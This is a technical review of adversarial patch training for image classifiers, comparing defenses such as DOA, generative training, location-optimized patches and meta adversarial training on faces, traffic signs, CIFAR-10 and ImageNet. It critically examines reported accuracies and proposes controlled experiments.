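The face experiments use 300 to 500 photographs of each of the ten people. Before DOA, the network classified 98.9% of the 470 test photographs correctly.

Wu and colleagues optimized a square universal patch on 27 photographs, three of each person except the target, while varying the patch's position and orientation. When the patch covered 10% of the image, the undefended classifier's accuracy was 41.2%. DOA with a 100 × 50 rectangle raised this to 97.8%, and the three other versions of DOA all exceeded 96%. Randomized smoothing reached at most 58.8%, and training on faint changes at most 53.6%.

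The eyeglass attack is a harder test than a universal patch, because the attacker optimizes the colours of the frames, which cover 6.5% of the image, for each photograph. In the tests of Wu and colleagues, classifiers trained with DOA did far better than those trained on faint changes. The most robust of the latter had less than 40% accuracy against strong versions of this attack, and their clean accuracy had fallen below 70%.

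Li and Ji later repeated the eyeglass and sticker experiments and added their own generative training. The table gives accuracy in percent. Clean accuracy for signs covers all 16 kinds, while the sticker attack uses only the 40 stop signs.

| Training | Faces, clean | Eyeglasses, 300 steps | Signs, clean | Stickers, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 24.3 |
| Faint changes | 97.3 | 36.6 | 97.5 | 42.5 |
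| DOA, gradient search | 99.2 | 81.9 | 95.6 | 82.8 |
| DOA, exhaustive search | 99.0 | 85.9 | 92.9 | 90.8 |
| Generative | 99.6 | 94.9 | 98.5 | 94.6 |

The rerun closely matches the original sticker results, which is reassuring, although Li and Ji used the same data and the same kind of network. Against eyeglasses, generative training was 9 points more accurate than DOA, or about 42 of the 470 photographs, which is too large a gap to be due to sampling chance. Its 3.8-point lead on the stop signs amounts to one or two signs and may be due to chance.

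It is less clear why generative training did better on faces. Li and Ji credit the joint choice of position and pixels, but they also trained for 1,000 epochs, compared with five for DOA. Running DOA for much longer would show how much of the gap comes from training length.

Telling ten people apart is also easy. The classifier can use any feature that separates them, and a patch that hides or distorts one feature may leave many others intact. When a system has to tell thousands of people apart, a smaller distortion can cause a mistake.

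DOA also improved accuracy against the other visible shapes that Wu and colleagues tested on faces: a large triangle, a group of small shapes and a heart covering 8% of the face. It did not protect faces against faint changes to the whole image. When every pixel could change by up to 4 brightness levels, the undefended face classifier had 1.7% accuracy and the DOA versions had between 0.4% and 3.4%. On road signs, DOA helped somewhat against these changes, raising accuracy from 61.6% to between 77% and 80%.

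### CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs

Rao and colleagues tested adversarial patch training on larger datasets and with much stronger attacks. The table shows their networks' error rates in percent, on clean images and under an attack with 33 runs per image and full position search.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.7 | 100.0 | 2.7 | 98.8 |
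| Patches with random colours | 9.1 | 99.9 | 2.0 | 79.9 |
| Location-optimized patches, full search | 8.8 | 45.1 | 2.7 | 10.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded on every image against the ordinary classifier, and on about 40% of the images that the classifier trained with full search would otherwise have classified correctly. This is a big improvement, but the trained classifier is still not secure. On the German signs, the corresponding share was only about 8%.

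The middle row shows that the training patches need optimized pixels. Patches with random colours hide just as much of the image, but training on them gave almost no robustness on CIFAR-10 and only a little on traffic signs.

Rao and colleagues also report a CIFAR-10 classifier with a lower robust error than the 45.1% for full search. It was trained on randomly placed patches, with 50 pixel steps per attack instead of 25, and had a robust error of 35.7% under the same strongest attack. The network can therefore learn to be more robust than it became with full search.

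The attacks used 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which is enough to establish a fall from 100% to 45.1%. But Rao and colleagues trained only one network for each row of their results, and a second run from different random weights could give a result several points higher or lower.

Training on patches made for individual images also seems to protect classifiers well against universal patches, which an attacker designs in advance for many images. Rao and colleagues computed universal patches on the last 1,000 test images, placing each patch at a random position that stayed the same for every image. With one class as the target, the robust error was 74.8% for the ordinary classifier and 9.1% for the one trained with full search. DOA's results on faces follow the same pattern.

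### Why clean accuracy fell on American signs

Adversarial patch training did not lower accuracy on clean images, although training on images with faint changes usually does. Rao and colleagues expect that this is because patched images differ so much from clean ones that learning to classify them doesn't affect performance on clean images. They add that the patches may even act as regularization by discouraging the network from fitting quirks of the training images.

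Patches with random colours also reduced the clean error on CIFAR-10, from 9.7% to 9.1%, which is consistent with a regularizing effect. The further drop to 8.8% is too small to conclude much from, because the errors of classifiers trained on optimized patches ranged from 8.7% to 10.1%.

But distance from clean images cannot be the whole explanation. DOA's rectangles also change the image drastically, yet DOA with exhaustive search reduced accuracy on American signs from 98.7% to 92.5%, which means 86 mistakes instead of 15 on the 1,148 clean validation images. *Sparse-PGD* is another counterexample. Replacing 20 scattered pixels can move a CIFAR-10 image more than twice as far as a faint change of 8 brightness levels per pixel, but the most robust classifier trained on such attacks had 89.8% clean accuracy, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary one.

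A better explanation for the results on signs is that DOA often hides the symbol that identifies the sign. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, measured the effect of hiding parts of German signs of 32 × 32 pixels. A blank 9 × 9 mask at the border caused only about 3% error in an ordinary classifier. At the four positions over the centre, the error was between 50% and 59%, because speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same when the mask hides the digits.

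On a speed limit sign, DOA's grey rectangle probably covers the digits. Results from the different versions of DOA support this explanation. With 7 × 7 rectangles, clean accuracy was between 92.5% and 94.2% after training with exhaustive search, and between 95.5% and 96.5% with gradient search, which tries far fewer grey positions. Accuracy on clean stop signs stayed at 100% throughout, as one would expect for a sign with a distinctive shape and a large word.

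The face results also fit this explanation, since most of the face stays visible. Clean accuracy after DOA was between 97.4% and 98.7% in the original experiments, close to the undefended network's 98.9%. Rao and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping patches away from the centre of the image.

Generative training is harder to explain this way. It allows patches anywhere on the American signs, yet clean accuracy was 98.5%. The generator may have placed its patches away from the digits, or thousands of epochs may have given the classifier time to recover from any early loss. The clean images that make up half of each batch in adversarial patch training may also matter. An easy test would be to mix clean images into DOA's batches on the American signs.

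Keeping patches away from the centre of the image also makes the robustness results on German traffic signs look better. The 10.6% robust error applies only to patches near the edge, and a patch over the digits of a speed limit sign could cause many more errors.

### Later experiments on CIFAR-10

Shao, Perera and colleagues (2022), in *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning*, used the rectangular occlusion attack on CIFAR-10 for a different problem, in which the classifier learns only six of the ten classes and must also recognize images that belong to none of those six. They repeated the experiment with three random choices of six classes.

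On images from the six known classes, ROA reduced an undefended ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.1% to 32.9%. Accuracy under the attack was 87.5% with standard adversarial training and 89.6% with Shao and colleagues' method, which adds layers that filter noise out of the network's internal features, as well as a second network that learns from clean images and exchanges predictions with the first. The 2.1-point improvement over standard adversarial training is smaller than the variation between the three choices of classes, about 2.4 to 3 points.

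The attack also made unfamiliar images harder to detect. Shao and colleagues measure detection on a scale where 50% is random guessing and 100% is perfect separation of known and unknown classes. Under attack, the undefended network's score fell from 81.2% to 54.1%, barely better than guessing. Adversarial training brought the score back to 76.4%, and their own method brought it to 79.9%.

These accuracies are much higher than the 54.9% implied by Rao and colleagues' robust error, but the two tests have little in common. Choosing among six classes is easier than among ten, and Rao and colleagues attacked each image 33 times. Shao and colleagues do not give the size of the rectangle or say whether the classifiers were trained on ROA or on faint changes. If the classifiers were trained only on faint changes, 87.5% would be surprisingly high given how poorly such training did in Wu and colleagues'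 experiments, and a weak attack might explain it.

*Sparse-PGD* is the closest thing to a recent repeat of patch training on CIFAR-10. It reports 55.9% robust accuracy against 5 × 5 patches, almost the same as the result of Rao and colleagues, though its patches have well under half as many pixels. The smaller patches may go anywhere, including over the object, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer training is worse.

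### A rerun of DOA that went badly

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) proposes a defense in which a camera moves to get a better view, and uses DOA as one of its baselines. In the first task, face verification, a network decides whether two pictures show the same person. DOA lowered accuracy on clean pairs from 88.9% to 79.6%. With patches covering 8% of the image, attackers who knew the network's weights could pass as someone else in 90% to 97% of cases, about as often as with no defense.

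The training attack seems to have been very weak, which may explain what looks like a serious failure. According to the main text, it took ten PGD steps of 2 brightness levels each, so no pixel value could change by more than 20 levels. Wu and colleagues used 30 steps of 8 levels or 50 steps of 4, enough to turn grey into any colour. An appendix to the 2025 paper mentions DOA's default settings instead, so it is unclear which attack the training used. Face verification may also be harder to defend than a choice among ten people.

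DOA did much better in the same paper's second task, classifying rendered images of scanned objects. The patches covered 20% of the object as seen from the front. DOA reduced the success rates of three white-box attacks from 94–100% to about 7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 87.3%. But an attack adapted to the defense still succeeded 59.8% of the time, so the 7% figure greatly overstates how safe the classifier was.

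### Blank masks and certified accuracy on signs

Much of the newer work on patches aims to prove robustness. For German traffic signs, Saxena and colleagues combine a certified defense called PatchCleanser with training on blank masks. Their patches cover 2.4% of the image and can be placed anywhere, including over the sign's symbol.

PatchCleanser uses 36 masks, arranged so that at least one completely covers any patch the attacker could place. It classifies the image once with each mask. If all the predictions match, it returns that prediction. Otherwise, it takes each masked image whose prediction differs from the majority and classifies it again with every mask in the set added in turn. If a minority prediction stays the same under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns it; if none does, it returns the majority prediction.

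The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under all 666 single masks and pairs of masks. If it does and an attacker adds a patch, one of the masks covers the patch completely, so the answer under that mask is correct and stays correct whatever second mask is added. A wrong answer under any other mask becomes correct when the second mask covers the patch. The correct answer is therefore accepted if it is in the minority, and no wrong answer can replace it if it is in the majority.

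The condition is hard to meet on traffic signs because some of the masks hide the symbol. With ordinary training, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 1.7% of 2,000 test images for a small network and 4.8% for a larger ResNet-50. They then trained the same networks on images covered by random pairs of the defense's own masks, favouring masks near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. With the defense running, accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.6 points for the small network and 2.4 for the ResNet-50.

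The certified accuracy of 60.0% is lower than the 89.4% that Rao and colleagues measured on German signs, but it holds against any patch of that size in any position. The patches are also much smaller than the ones Rao and colleagues used, so the two figures do not show which kind of training is better.

Saxena and colleagues also tested their networks against optimized patches without PatchCleanser. The attack was fairly light, optimizing each patch for 100 steps at one random position. Training on blank masks raised the ResNet-50's accuracy under this attack from 76.6% to 80.7% but lowered the small network's from 76.1% to 70.0%. Like Rao and colleagues' training with random colours, learning to recognize partly hidden signs did not reliably make classifiers robust to optimized pixels.

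## Robustness gained on ImageNet

ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, many of which are similar, such as dog breeds. Networks usually process the photographs at 224 × 224 pixels. Because so many classes are similar, good results on small datasets may not carry over to ImageNet.

### DOA and generative training on VGG-19

Li and Ji compared DOA with their own generative training on ImageNet, using VGG-19, a 19-layer network from 2014. They attacked the trained classifiers with patches made using the method from *LaVAN*. The table gives percent accuracy for patches covering different shares of the image.

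| Training | Clean | 1% patch | 2% patch | 5% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.6 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Faint changes | 62.4 | 45.4 | 37.8 | 12.0 |
| DOA, gradient search | 61.9 | 52.8 | 51.1 | 47.3 |
| DOA, exhaustive search | 62.0 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 50.6 |
| Generative | 62.2 | 58.3 | 56.9 | 53.2 |

Under 5% patches, the ordinary classifier was almost always wrong, while DOA with exhaustive search still classified half of the images correctly. It kept 82% of its clean accuracy, compared with 86% for generative training and 19% for training on faint changes.

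Generative training did 2.6 points better than the best version of DOA under 5% patches and 4.1 points better under 1% patches. As with faces, the reason may be longer training rather than better patches.

The test attack was probably fairly weak. *LaVAN* does not optimize the patch's position, and Li and Ji ran it for only 50 steps in their other experiments. In Rao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, 50 steps were far too few to reveal most of the errors. The test patches were also smaller than the training patches. They covered 5% of the image, or about 50 × 50 pixels, while the training patches were 70 × 70 pixels, almost twice the area.

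On faces, Li and Ji also attacked the trained classifiers with ROA and with their own generator, using patches that covered 10% of the image. DOA's accuracy was 88.1% against ROA and 86.9% against the generator. They report no such test on ImageNet, so nobody knows how accurate the ImageNet classifiers would be against an attack that optimizes the patch's position.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. In a separate experiment, *LaVAN* patches covering 1% of the image succeeded against the ordinary classifier on 89.2% of images. With a clean accuracy of 76.6%, that should leave about 8% of images correctly classified, but the table gives 41.4%. For 2% and 5% patches, the success rates imply accuracies of about 5.5% and 1.7%, which are higher than those in the table. The two experiments must have used different settings. The ranking of the defenses should still hold if every classifier in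 the table faced the same attack, but the absolute figures are less reliable.

### Why clean accuracy fell

All four defended classifiers had a clean accuracy of about 62%. Li and Ji give the original network's accuracy as 76.6% in one place and 72.4% in another, so the loss could be more than 14 points or about 10. *Vax-a-Net*, which also started from a pretrained VGG-19, measured 69.2%. Differences in how the images were cropped and resized could explain gaps of this size, so comparisons between the two papers are accurate only to within several points.

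The small training set is the most likely cause of the loss. Li and Ji trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten per class, less than 1% of the full training set. VGG-19 has about 144 million weights, and many passes over so few photographs can easily make it overfit them and lose some of what it learned from the rest.

Training on four rather different attacks led to clean accuracies within half a point of each other, which supports this explanation. If patches had lowered clean accuracy by hiding objects, training on faint changes should have lowered it less, because faint changes hide nothing. However, training on faint changes usually lowers clean accuracy even with plenty of data, so part of the agreement could be coincidence.

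The learning rate may have added to the loss of clean accuracy. Generative training on ImageNet started at 0.001, while *Vax-a-Net* fine-tuned the same kind of network at 0.0000002, a rate 5,000 times lower, and reported no loss of clean accuracy. *Vax-a-Net* also used the full training set and included clean images in the training loss, and any of these differences could matter. Fine-tuning VGG-19 on the same 10,000 photographs without patches would be a simple control. If its accuracy also fell to about 62%, the patches would not be the cause.

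The loss matters a good deal in practice, because most images a classifier sees carry no patch. Suppose a share q of the images carries a 5% patch. By the figures in the table, DOA with exhaustive search has higher overall accuracy than ordinary training only if

`62.0 * (1 - q) + 50.6 * q > 76.6 * (1 - q) + 0.1 * q`

which requires q to be above 22%. Average accuracy is not the only concern when an attacker can choose which images to attack, but few developers would give up so much accuracy to guard against a rare event. Whether the loss comes from the method or from the training set therefore largely decides whether the method is usable on ImageNet.

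### Vax-a-Net and randomly placed patches

*Vax-a-Net* trains a generator of universal patches alongside the classifier and places the patches at random. Each patch is round, covers between 1% and 25% of the image, and is rotated randomly by up to 45 degrees. The classifier's loss has three parts: one for patched images, one for clean images, and one with double weight for clean images of the classes that the patches imitate.

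The test used 50,000 ImageNet images and the patches of Brown and colleagues, which were optimized against the network under attack and placed at random positions in the images. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Network | 10% patch, undefended | 10% patch, defended | 25% patch, undefended | 25% patch, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 4.1 | 41.0 | 0.6 | 14.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 6.8 | 51.3 | 1.4 | 23.5 |
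| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 9.3 | 60.7 | 2.3 | 35.0 |

The defense helped all three networks, and the more accurate networks remained more accurate under attack. A second attack, which uses a different kind of optimization, gave nearly the same result on VGG-19 (42.2% with 10% patches). This makes it less likely that the classifier had learned to resist only one style of patch.

The defended network had 64.2% accuracy when the attacker optimized the 10% patches against the undefended VGG-19, but only 41.0% when the attacker optimized them against the defended network itself. The lower figure is therefore the better measure of the defense's robustness.

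Even that figure may be too high, because each patch was optimized to produce a specific wrong class. The defended VGG-19 assigned the attacker's target class to only 5.3% of images, down from 91.0%, but it assigned some other wrong class to about 54%. Many of those images would have been misclassified without a patch. Still, a patch optimized to cause any misclassification would probably cause more errors than these targeted patches did.

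The patches in training and testing also imitated the same ten classes. A classifier could do well on this test by never predicting those classes. *Vax-a-Net* reports that the defended VGG-19 correctly classified 90.8% of clean images from these classes, up from 61.6%, which rules this out. But the main test does not measure how well the network resists patches that imitate the other 990 classes.

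*Vax-a-Net* also describes a small test with real objects. It used 126 phone photographs of objects from 47 classes, with a patch that imitated a pot pie on or near each object. The undefended VGG-19 classified 84 photographs as "potpie" and nine correctly. The defended network classified five as "potpie" and 71 correctly. The test used the same patch on both networks, so the attacker probably had not adapted it to the defense, but the result suggests that some of the robustness carries over from digital images to photographs.

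### A stock of patches on Tiny ImageNet

In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) also train on patches at random positions, but they keep a stock of patches instead of training a generator. They use Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes and 64 × 64 pixel images. Their patches are 24 × 24 pixels, about 14% of the image.

A strong universal patch takes thousands of optimization steps, which is far too many to repeat for every batch. But the network changes only slightly from one batch to the next, so a patch that worked a moment ago is a good starting point for the next attack. Meta adversarial training uses this as follows:

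1. Before training, fill the stock with 1,000 patches. Each is a shrunken training photograph of one class, which becomes that patch's target, and has its own step size.
2. For each training image, draw five patches from the stock and a random position for each. Keep the combination with the highest loss.
3. Improve that patch with five gradient steps towards its target class.
4. Train the network on the image with the improved patch.
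5. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved one:

`stored patch ← 0.75 * stored patch + 0.25 * improved patch`

The last step improves the stored patches over the whole training run, even though each attack is short. The targets and step sizes keep the patches varied. Step 2 includes a small position search, since each of the five patches has its own position. When Metzen and colleagues drew only one combination, accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 53% to 48%, but this drop does not show how much of the benefit came from position.

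They attacked the trained networks with universal patches optimized for 2,500 steps, trying 21 combinations of step size and momentum for each kind of attack. One attack started from random colours and another from a shrunken photograph. A third allowed only smooth patterns, which can be easier to optimize, and a fourth started from patches that had worked against the network earlier in its training. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

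| Training | Clean | Random start | Photograph start | Smooth patterns | Earlier patches | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Standard adversarial | 57 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 6 |
| Shared adversarial | 58 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 33 | 6 |
| Universal adversarial | 49 | 41 | 9 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Meta adversarial | 59 | 56 | 55 | 53 | 55 | 53 |

All four defenses train the classifier on patches. Standard adversarial training optimizes a new patch for each image, and shared adversarial training optimizes one for each batch of 128 images. Universal adversarial training keeps a single patch for the whole run and updates it by one gradient step per batch.

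Meta adversarial training produced by far the most robust network, and its clean accuracy was four points higher than that of the ordinarily trained network. This is further evidence that training on patches need not reduce clean accuracy, even when the patches are large and may cover the object. The network was trained from random weights on all of Tiny ImageNet, so it did not have the shortage of data that probably hurt the VGG-19 classifiers.

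Metzen and colleagues also tried *Sparse-RS*, an attack that does not use gradients. The network trained by their method had 56.9% accuracy under this attack, slightly higher than under the strongest gradient attack, so uninformative gradients are unlikely to explain the network's robustness.

Training with this method took about two days on one graphics card, an hour longer than standard adversarial training with the same number of steps. Ordinary training took 11 hours.

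### Why the starting patch mattered

The network trained with universal adversarial training had 41% accuracy against patches optimized from random colours, but only 9% against patches optimized from a photograph. The threat model allows both kinds of patch, so the network's accuracy against the worst allowed patch is at most 9%.

The training method explains much of the difference between attacks that start from random colours and attacks that start from a photograph. Its single patch starts from random colours and changes slowly, so the network is trained on a narrow range of patterns. The network can learn to resist those patterns and to hinder optimization from a random start, while remaining vulnerable to other patches. A photograph already has edges and textures that the network associates with some class, and optimization from there reaches patches that the network was not trained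 on.

A variant of meta adversarial training supports this explanation, since even the 1,000 patches in its stock were not varied enough when Metzen and colleagues started them all from random colours instead of photographs. Accuracy stayed at 56% against attacks with a random start, but fell to 32% against attacks that started from a photograph and to 23% under the strongest attack.

This concern also applies to the methods that choose a position. Rao and colleagues start every patch from random colours in both training and testing, and Metzen and colleagues point out that it is unclear how well DOA would withstand their stronger attacks. Either method could easily be tested with patches that start from photographs.

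### Do image-specific patches protect against universal ones?

The 6% for standard adversarial training seems to contradict Rao and colleagues' claim that training on image-specific patches also protects against universal ones. Their evidence was a robust error of only 9.1% on CIFAR-10.

Rao and colleagues based the claim partly on Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, who give a simple argument for it. An attacker who may choose a different patch d for each image x can always choose the same one every time. With L(x, d) as the loss on image x with patch d,

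`max over d of [average over x of L(x, d)] ≤ average over x of [max over d of L(x, d)]`

The left side is the strongest universal attack and the right side is the strongest image-specific one. A classifier that resists every image-specific patch therefore also resists every universal patch of the same size at the same positions.

Shafahi and colleagues' evidence concerns faint changes to the whole image, not patches. On CIFAR-10, a universal change of up to 8 brightness levels reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 95.2% to 9.2%. A classifier trained on image-specific changes had 86.1% accuracy against universal changes, compared with 87.3% on clean images. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) likewise found adversarial training surprisingly effective against universal changes.

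The argument is sound, but it applies only to classifiers that resist image-specific attacks. Metzen and colleagues trained their classifier on such attacks, but it evidently did not become robust to them. Any universal patch is also a permitted image-specific patch, so the classifier's 6% accuracy against universal patches is an upper limit on its accuracy against image-specific ones.

A weak training attack probably explains this failure. Each patch started from random colours and was optimized for only five steps. The step size was drawn at random between 0.0001 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, so half of the patches had a step size below about 0.003. Five such steps change a pixel value by less than 0.016, or about 4 of the 255 brightness levels. At least half of the training patches were therefore little more than random colours. Training on random colours also gave almost no robustness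 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Rao and colleagues trained with 25 steps of 0.1.

Small steps cannot be the only problem, because shared adversarial training used steps of 0.2 and had the same 6% accuracy under the strongest attack. Five steps from a random start may be too few to find a strong patch, whatever their size. Meta adversarial training also takes only five steps, but it starts from patches that have been improving since training began.

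The tests differed as well. Rao and colleagues report results for universal patches aimed at one class, which left the ordinary classifier correct on about a quarter of the images. Metzen and colleagues used patches that left their ordinary classifier correct on only 2%, covered more than twice as large a share of the image, and could overlap the object. Few of their attack settings with a random start did much damage to the network with standard adversarial training, so a tester who tried only one or two might have thought it robust.

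The 9.1% error that Rao and colleagues report is therefore probably too low. But if the 45.1% error under image-specific patches is about right, no universal patch off the centre of the image can raise the error much above that. The two sets of results are compatible because image-specific training can protect against universal patches, provided the training attack is strong enough.

A fairer comparison would repeat standard adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet with 25 larger steps per patch. This would take eight or nine days on the same graphics card, since the computation grows with the number of steps. Testing meta adversarial training against image-specific patches would take much less time. Its 53% accuracy is only an upper limit for those patches, and its true accuracy could be much lower.

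### ImageNet defenses in 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained an ImageNet classifier on location-optimized patches, or to have compared a newer defense with that kind of training. That includes studies of vision transformers, which cut an image into tiles and process them as a sequence. Li and Ji's 2021 results on VGG-19 remain the closest thing to a direct test.

*IPG* (2025) still uses adversarial training on patches. It generates varied patches and trains on an equal mix of patched and clean images, but with models for COCO, a dataset used mainly for object detection. Its adversarially trained model was somewhat less accurate on clean images than the original. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* includes an ImageNet classifier adversarially trained on faint changes rather than patches. A ready-made 5% patch at random positions fooled this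 classifier on 36% of images, almost as often as it fooled the ordinary network (39%).

Most of the newer ImageNet work tries to remove or cover the patch when the classifier is in use. In *Filtered-ViT*, Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) smooth out suspicious areas before a transformer classifies the image. Their system's accuracy was 79.8% on clean images and 46.3% on images with four patches, each covering 1% of the image. They put the patches in the four corners, so they did not test positions where patches might do more harm. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) applies random transformations to some of a transformer's tiles. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) study how to detect images that contain a patch.

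Other work aims to prove robustness. *MRCert* (2026) certifies a transformer's predictions by masking parts of the image, after training it on masked images rather than on optimized patches. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, wherever it is placed. Generative training reached 56.9% under an actual attack, but with a much weaker network.

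The computation required may be one reason nobody has repeated patch training on the full dataset. Rao and colleagues' recipe with full position search takes about 30 times as much computation as ordinary training, whatever the size of the dataset. Fine-tuning with DOA takes much less. If it tests a grey patch at 30 positions and then runs 30 PGD steps for each image, five epochs take the equivalent of about 630 forward passes per training image, compared with 270 for an ordinary run of 90 epochs. A laboratory that can train an ImageNet classifier from scratch could therefore run DOA on all 1.2 million photographs with a little over twice the computation, and find out whether clean accuracy still falls.

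## Whether position matters as much as pixels

Rao and colleagues tested whether training patches need to appear in many places, whether an algorithm needs to search for the most damaging places, and whether that search is a better use of computation than extra steps on the pixels. Their results strongly support varying the position, but they are much less clear about whether searching for it helps and whether the search is worth the computation.

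### Fixed, random and searched positions

The table gives the robust error, in percent, of four of their models under the heaviest attack with full position search.

| Training patches | CIFAR-10 | German signs |
|---|---|---|
| Random colours, random positions | 99.9 | 79.9 |
| Optimized pixels, one fixed position | 85.1 | 93.9 |
| Optimized pixels, random positions | 63.3 | 16.4 |
| Optimized pixels, full position search | 45.1 | 10.6 |

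The two models trained with patches at random positions differ only in whether the patch pixels were optimized. Optimizing them cut the error by 36.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 63.5 points on the signs. With optimized pixels, moving the training patches from one fixed position to random ones cut the error by 21.8 and 77.5 points, respectively. Adding full position search to the random starting positions cut it by another 18.2 and 5.8 points.

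The 5.8-point improvement on signs is large relative to the few errors that were left. Subtracting each model's error on clean images gives the error due to patches. Search reduced this error by nearly half on signs, from 14.3% to 7.9%, and by a third on CIFAR-10, from 54.2% to 36.3%.

On signs, training at one fixed position did even worse than training on random colours. Rao and colleagues take this as a hint that a patch's position may affect robustness more than its content. But their fixed position, near the upper left corner, was unusually harmless on signs. Optimized patches there raised an ordinary classifier's error only to 12.5%, compared with 95.4% for patches at random positions. The model therefore trained on patches that could do little damage, and a more vulnerable fixed position might have given a better result. Still, the 12.5% shows how much position can matter to an attack,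 since thousands of steps of pixel optimization achieved very little at that position.

Training with varied positions also improved robustness to patches at the fixed position. On CIFAR-10, the model trained at the fixed position had an error of 63.4% against patches there, compared with 51.0% for the model trained at random positions and 27.9% for the one trained with full search, although the latter two had rarely seen a patch in exactly that spot. Under a light attack of three 50-step runs, the three errors were almost equal (12.7%, 13.2% and 11.1%). Perhaps a network trained on a patch that never moves learns to resist the patterns that 25 steps can produce in one spot, but not the more effective patterns that a longer attack finds.

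These figures also raise doubts about why search helped. Rao and colleagues search for positions so that the model trains on its weak spots. If that were the main benefit, search should help most against attacks that also search for weak spots. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the error by 18.2 points against such attacks, but by 21.3 points against patches that stayed at random positions and 23.1 points against patches at the fixed position. The search may instead have helped by producing stronger training patches, since it picks the best of several moves at each step. On signs, the corresponding reductions were 5.8, 3.9 and 0.1 points, which fits Rao and colleagues' reasoning much better.

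The results for random search, which tests one random direction per step instead of all four, are also hard to explain. The error was 62.8% on CIFAR-10, about the same as with no search, but 10.4% on signs, as good as with full search. One would expect a weaker search to give part of the benefit on both datasets.

### The equal-cost test

Searching for a patch position takes extra forward passes, which a developer could use for more pixel steps instead. Rao and colleagues therefore also compared models whose training attacks each used 50 forward passes. Fifty passes allow 50 pixel steps at a random position, 25 with random search, or ten with full search.

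On CIFAR-10, random positions gave the lowest robust error at 35.7%, compared with 56.5% for full search and 62.8% for random search. On signs, random search gave the lowest robust error at 10.4%, compared with 20.0% for random positions and 23.2% for full search.

The test doesn't count backward passes, though every pixel step needs one. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, as before, the attacks at random positions used more than twice as much computation as those with full search. The table adds the models from the main experiment and gives each training attack's total computation in forward passes. The errors are again percentages under the heaviest attack with full search.

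| Position in training | Pixel steps | Total computation | CIFAR-10 | German signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 10 | 70 | 56.5 | 23.2 |
| Random | 25 | 75 | 63.3 | 16.4 |
| Random search | 25 | 100 | 62.8 | 10.4 |
| Random | 50 | 150 | 35.7 | 20.0 |
| Full search | 25 | 175 | 45.1 | 10.6 |

This gives two fairly even comparisons between random positions and full search. With 70 to 75 passes, full search was better by 6.8 points on CIFAR-10 and worse by 6.8 points on signs. With 150 to 175 passes, it was worse by 9.4 points on CIFAR-10 and better by 9.4 points on signs. The matching margins are a coincidence, but because the results reversed, no general rule can be drawn from these models.

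On CIFAR-10, pixel steps seem to matter more than position search. Doubling the steps from 25 to 50 at random positions cut the error by 27.6 points, while adding full search cut it by 18.2 points and took slightly more computation. On signs, the same doubling raised the error from 16.4% to 20.0%. This increase may be due to chance, since there is no obvious reason why longer training attacks should make a classifier less robust.

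Rao and colleagues say that random positions may be the better choice when computation is limited, and they expect more efficient searches to do better than theirs. Both claims seem reasonable. For example, the gradient-based choice of position in the rectangular occlusion attack adds only a few dozen forward passes per attack, regardless of the number of pixel steps.

### An experiment that would settle it

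Rao and colleagues trained only one network for each setting, and nobody has measured how much the error varies between training runs. Metzen and colleagues averaged over five runs, but their comparison of five random draws with one did not separate the effect of position from that of the patch.

A better experiment would give every training attack the same total computation, about 150 forward passes:

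1. A random position and 50 pixel steps.
2. Random search and 37 pixel steps.
3. Full search and 21 pixel steps.
4. A choice among 27 random positions, made with one forward pass each, followed by 41 pixel steps at the worst of them.

Choosing among random positions would show whether a crude search is enough. The developer would train five networks for each method on each dataset and test them all with the same heavy attack. If errors vary by 3 points (one standard deviation) between runs of the same method, two methods would have to differ by about 4.4 points for the difference to be statistically significant. If errors vary by 6 points, the difference would have to be about 8.7 points, and even the 9.4-point gaps in the table would barely be significant.

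On CIFAR-10, these 20 training runs would take about as much computation as 520 ordinary ones. That is feasible for a network as small as ResNet-20, but it is a lot of computation for a single table. Repeating the experiment with two or four times the budget would also be useful, because extra pixel steps must eventually stop helping, and position search may then be a better use of the extra computation.

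To compare position with pixels directly, Rao and colleagues would also have needed models trained on random colours at a fixed position and at searched positions. They trained on random colours only at random positions, so their results cannot show whether searching for a position helps when the pixels are not optimized. Other work has tested that question with ready-made stickers and blank masks.

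### What an attacker gains from the position

Attacks on undefended classifiers give more direct evidence about position, because an attacker can move the patch without retraining the classifier. Li and Ji trained their patch generator both with learned positions and with random ones. The table gives the percentage of untargeted attacks that succeeded for patches covering different shares of the image.

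| Dataset and position | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, random | 35.4 | 58.8 | 82.7 | 96.5 |
| Faces, learned | 46.3 | 76.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| American signs, random | 35.1 | 59.4 | 86.3 | 93.5 |
| American signs, learned | 39.6 | 64.1 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
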